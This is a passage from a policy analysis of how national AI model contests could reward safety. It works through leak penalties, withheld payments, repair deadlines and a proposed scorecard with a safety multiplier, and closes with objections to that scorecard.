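In the earlier example of a data leak, a team in the contest skipped a security test because it cost 6 and saved the team only 5. The test makes a leak 5 percentage points less likely, so a penalty of 20 per leak would raise the saving to 6 and make the team indifferent. Any larger penalty would make the test worth running, and 20 is far less than the 300 that a leak costs other people. But if the organiser hears of only one leak in four, the penalty has to be above 80, which is twice the next instalment of support.

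Teams would respond to penalties for leaks partly by hiding them. If the penalty for a reported leak is 20 and a hidden leak has a 25% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding must be more than 80 to make reporting worthwhile. Deducting points works poorly because a team that expects to be eliminated has no use for them. Fines work better, but a young company may have no money left to pay them.

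The organiser can solve that by holding back part of each payment until the model has been in use for, say, a year without a serious incident. This also covers eliminated teams, whose models may stay in use. But the delay is expensive for small companies. One that borrows at 10% pays 2 in interest while it waits a year for a payment of 20. Holding back payment also requires the prize to be in cash, whereas Korea mainly gives processor time, which nobody can take back once a team has used it.

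A team could protect the withheld money by deploying its model as little as possible until the year ended, or by moving the service to another company. If the model's weights were open, the team could blame whoever modified it, and would often be partly right. The terms would have to list the kinds of incident that count, such as a leak from the team's own servers or a danger it knew about and did not disclose.

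### Deadlines, fixed standards and softer cuts

A team that finds a serious safety fault just before a fixed evaluation date has a reason to submit the model anyway. The organiser could give the team extra days to fix the fault without losing points.

Teams would then have a reason to report a fault two weeks before the deadline to gain extra time. To prevent this, the judges could keep a copy of the model as it stood on the original date and never give the repaired version a higher capability score than that copy. They could also ignore a loss of up to 2 points caused by the repair, since teams might otherwise prefer to leave the fault alone. The contest would still have to wait for the slowest repair, and the organiser would need someone to confirm that the fault is real.

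An absolute standard, like the fixed pass mark discussed earlier, eases the pressure only on teams that are well above it. If scoring another point raises such a team's chance of passing by only 1 percentage point instead of 5, and survival is worth 40, the team spends 34 units on safety instead of 10. The government also gives up control of its budget. If five teams pass when it expected four, it pays 200 instead of 160. Teams would argue for a low mark, and a mark set a year ahead may be far too easy by the time it applies.

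Softer cuts reduce what a dropped team loses. If a dropped team keeps half of its support, the survival value falls from 40 to 20, and a team scored only on capability doubles its safety compute from 10 units to 20. When the survival value starts at 170, halving it raises safety compute only from 1 unit to 3.5. A contest with several rounds and a large final prize would also have to reduce what teams lose by missing that prize.

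The drawbacks are that teams may try less hard and that a weak company might enter just for the consolation money. The loss of effort could be small, though, because in the simulations in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, people work hardest when competition is moderate.

### A sample scorecard (a proposal)

The proposed scorecard below is for a contest that narrows five teams to two in three rounds. No government has used it, and its numbers are starting points for debate.

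| Term | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and usefulness | 100 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| Safety multiplier | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Source of the safety score | Hidden questions and replayed conversations | New questions and conversations, plus paid outsiders | New questions and conversations, plus paid outsiders |
| Cash held back for a year | 5% of the support | 10% | 10% |
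| Support for the dropped team | Half, for six months | Half, for six months | Half, for six months |

A team must meet three requirements in every round. It must let an outside body test its model for dangerous capabilities and confirm that the safeguards match what it finds. It must pass a security inspection. Its safety rate must be at least 40% in each category, on a test hard enough that good models score in the middle of the range. The first requirement does not demand that the model do badly on dangerous tasks, because a model that programs well will usually also be better at finding weaknesses to attack, and a team should not have to make its model worse at programming to pass.

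The safety rate is the result in the team's worst category. JAI-Trust raised this option as an alternative to an average, which can hide a very low result. For example, results of 99, 98, 97 and 40 have a higher average than four results of 80. The multiplier is lowest at a safety rate of 40% and rises in a straight line to 1 at 90%. It stays at 1 above that, so that small differences among the safest models do not decide who is eliminated. If the scores of the two teams on either side of the cut-off differ by less than the margin of error, both teams stay.

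Team B, with 70 for capability and 90 for safety, would beat team A, with 80 and 50, in every round. The score would be 70 to 67.2 in the first round and 70 to 54.4 in the third. With survival values of 170, 173 and 200, the team in the 100-unit example would put about 21, 31 and 40 units into safety. If only capability counted, it would put in about 1 unit each round. The multiplier has a smaller effect in the first round because the judges need one round to find out how well their test works.

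### Objections to the scorecard

Governments hold these contests to get strong models, and this scorecard would give them weaker ones. A team that moves from 1 unit of safety to 40 lowers its capability result by 22%. A ministry that wants 95% of the world's best performance may reject that tradeoff, particularly when the leading foreign companies face no such rule. It could keep the gates and drop the multiplier, which would reduce capability less but leave teams no reason to exceed the minimum.

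Multiplying by a bad measure also does more damage than adding one. In the third round, a 5-point error in the safety rate of a team with 80 for capability would move its total by 3.2 points, the margin by which Motif lost its place in Korea. Using the worst category makes such errors more likely, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. Anyone who doubts that safety can yet be measured well enough to rank teams should prefer gates with a generous margin for error and a chance to repair. The risk is that such gates would stop almost nobody.

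The scorecard also measures only some of the work it is meant to protect. An inspector can check who has access to the servers on the day of the visit, but not whether the team's best security engineer has spent the past three months on training runs. If a team publishes its weights, the outside tests for dangerous capabilities matter more than the safety rate, and those tests' results are the hardest to turn into a number.

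An inspection, a hidden test and a year's wait for part of the money would burden a small start-up like Motif more than a large company like SK Telecom. The organiser could pay for the tests and hold back less money from small teams, though a small team's model can do as much harm as a large one's.

Finally, the body running the tournament would have to be willing to fail a team that its own government had chosen and paid for. If the science ministry appoints the testers, a strong team that fails the safety gate in the last round will probably get another chance. Teams that expect this will treat the gate as negotiable. A published rule on repairs, with a time limit and applied by an outside body, would make such an exception harder to grant, but a minister who wants a national champion could still change the rule.
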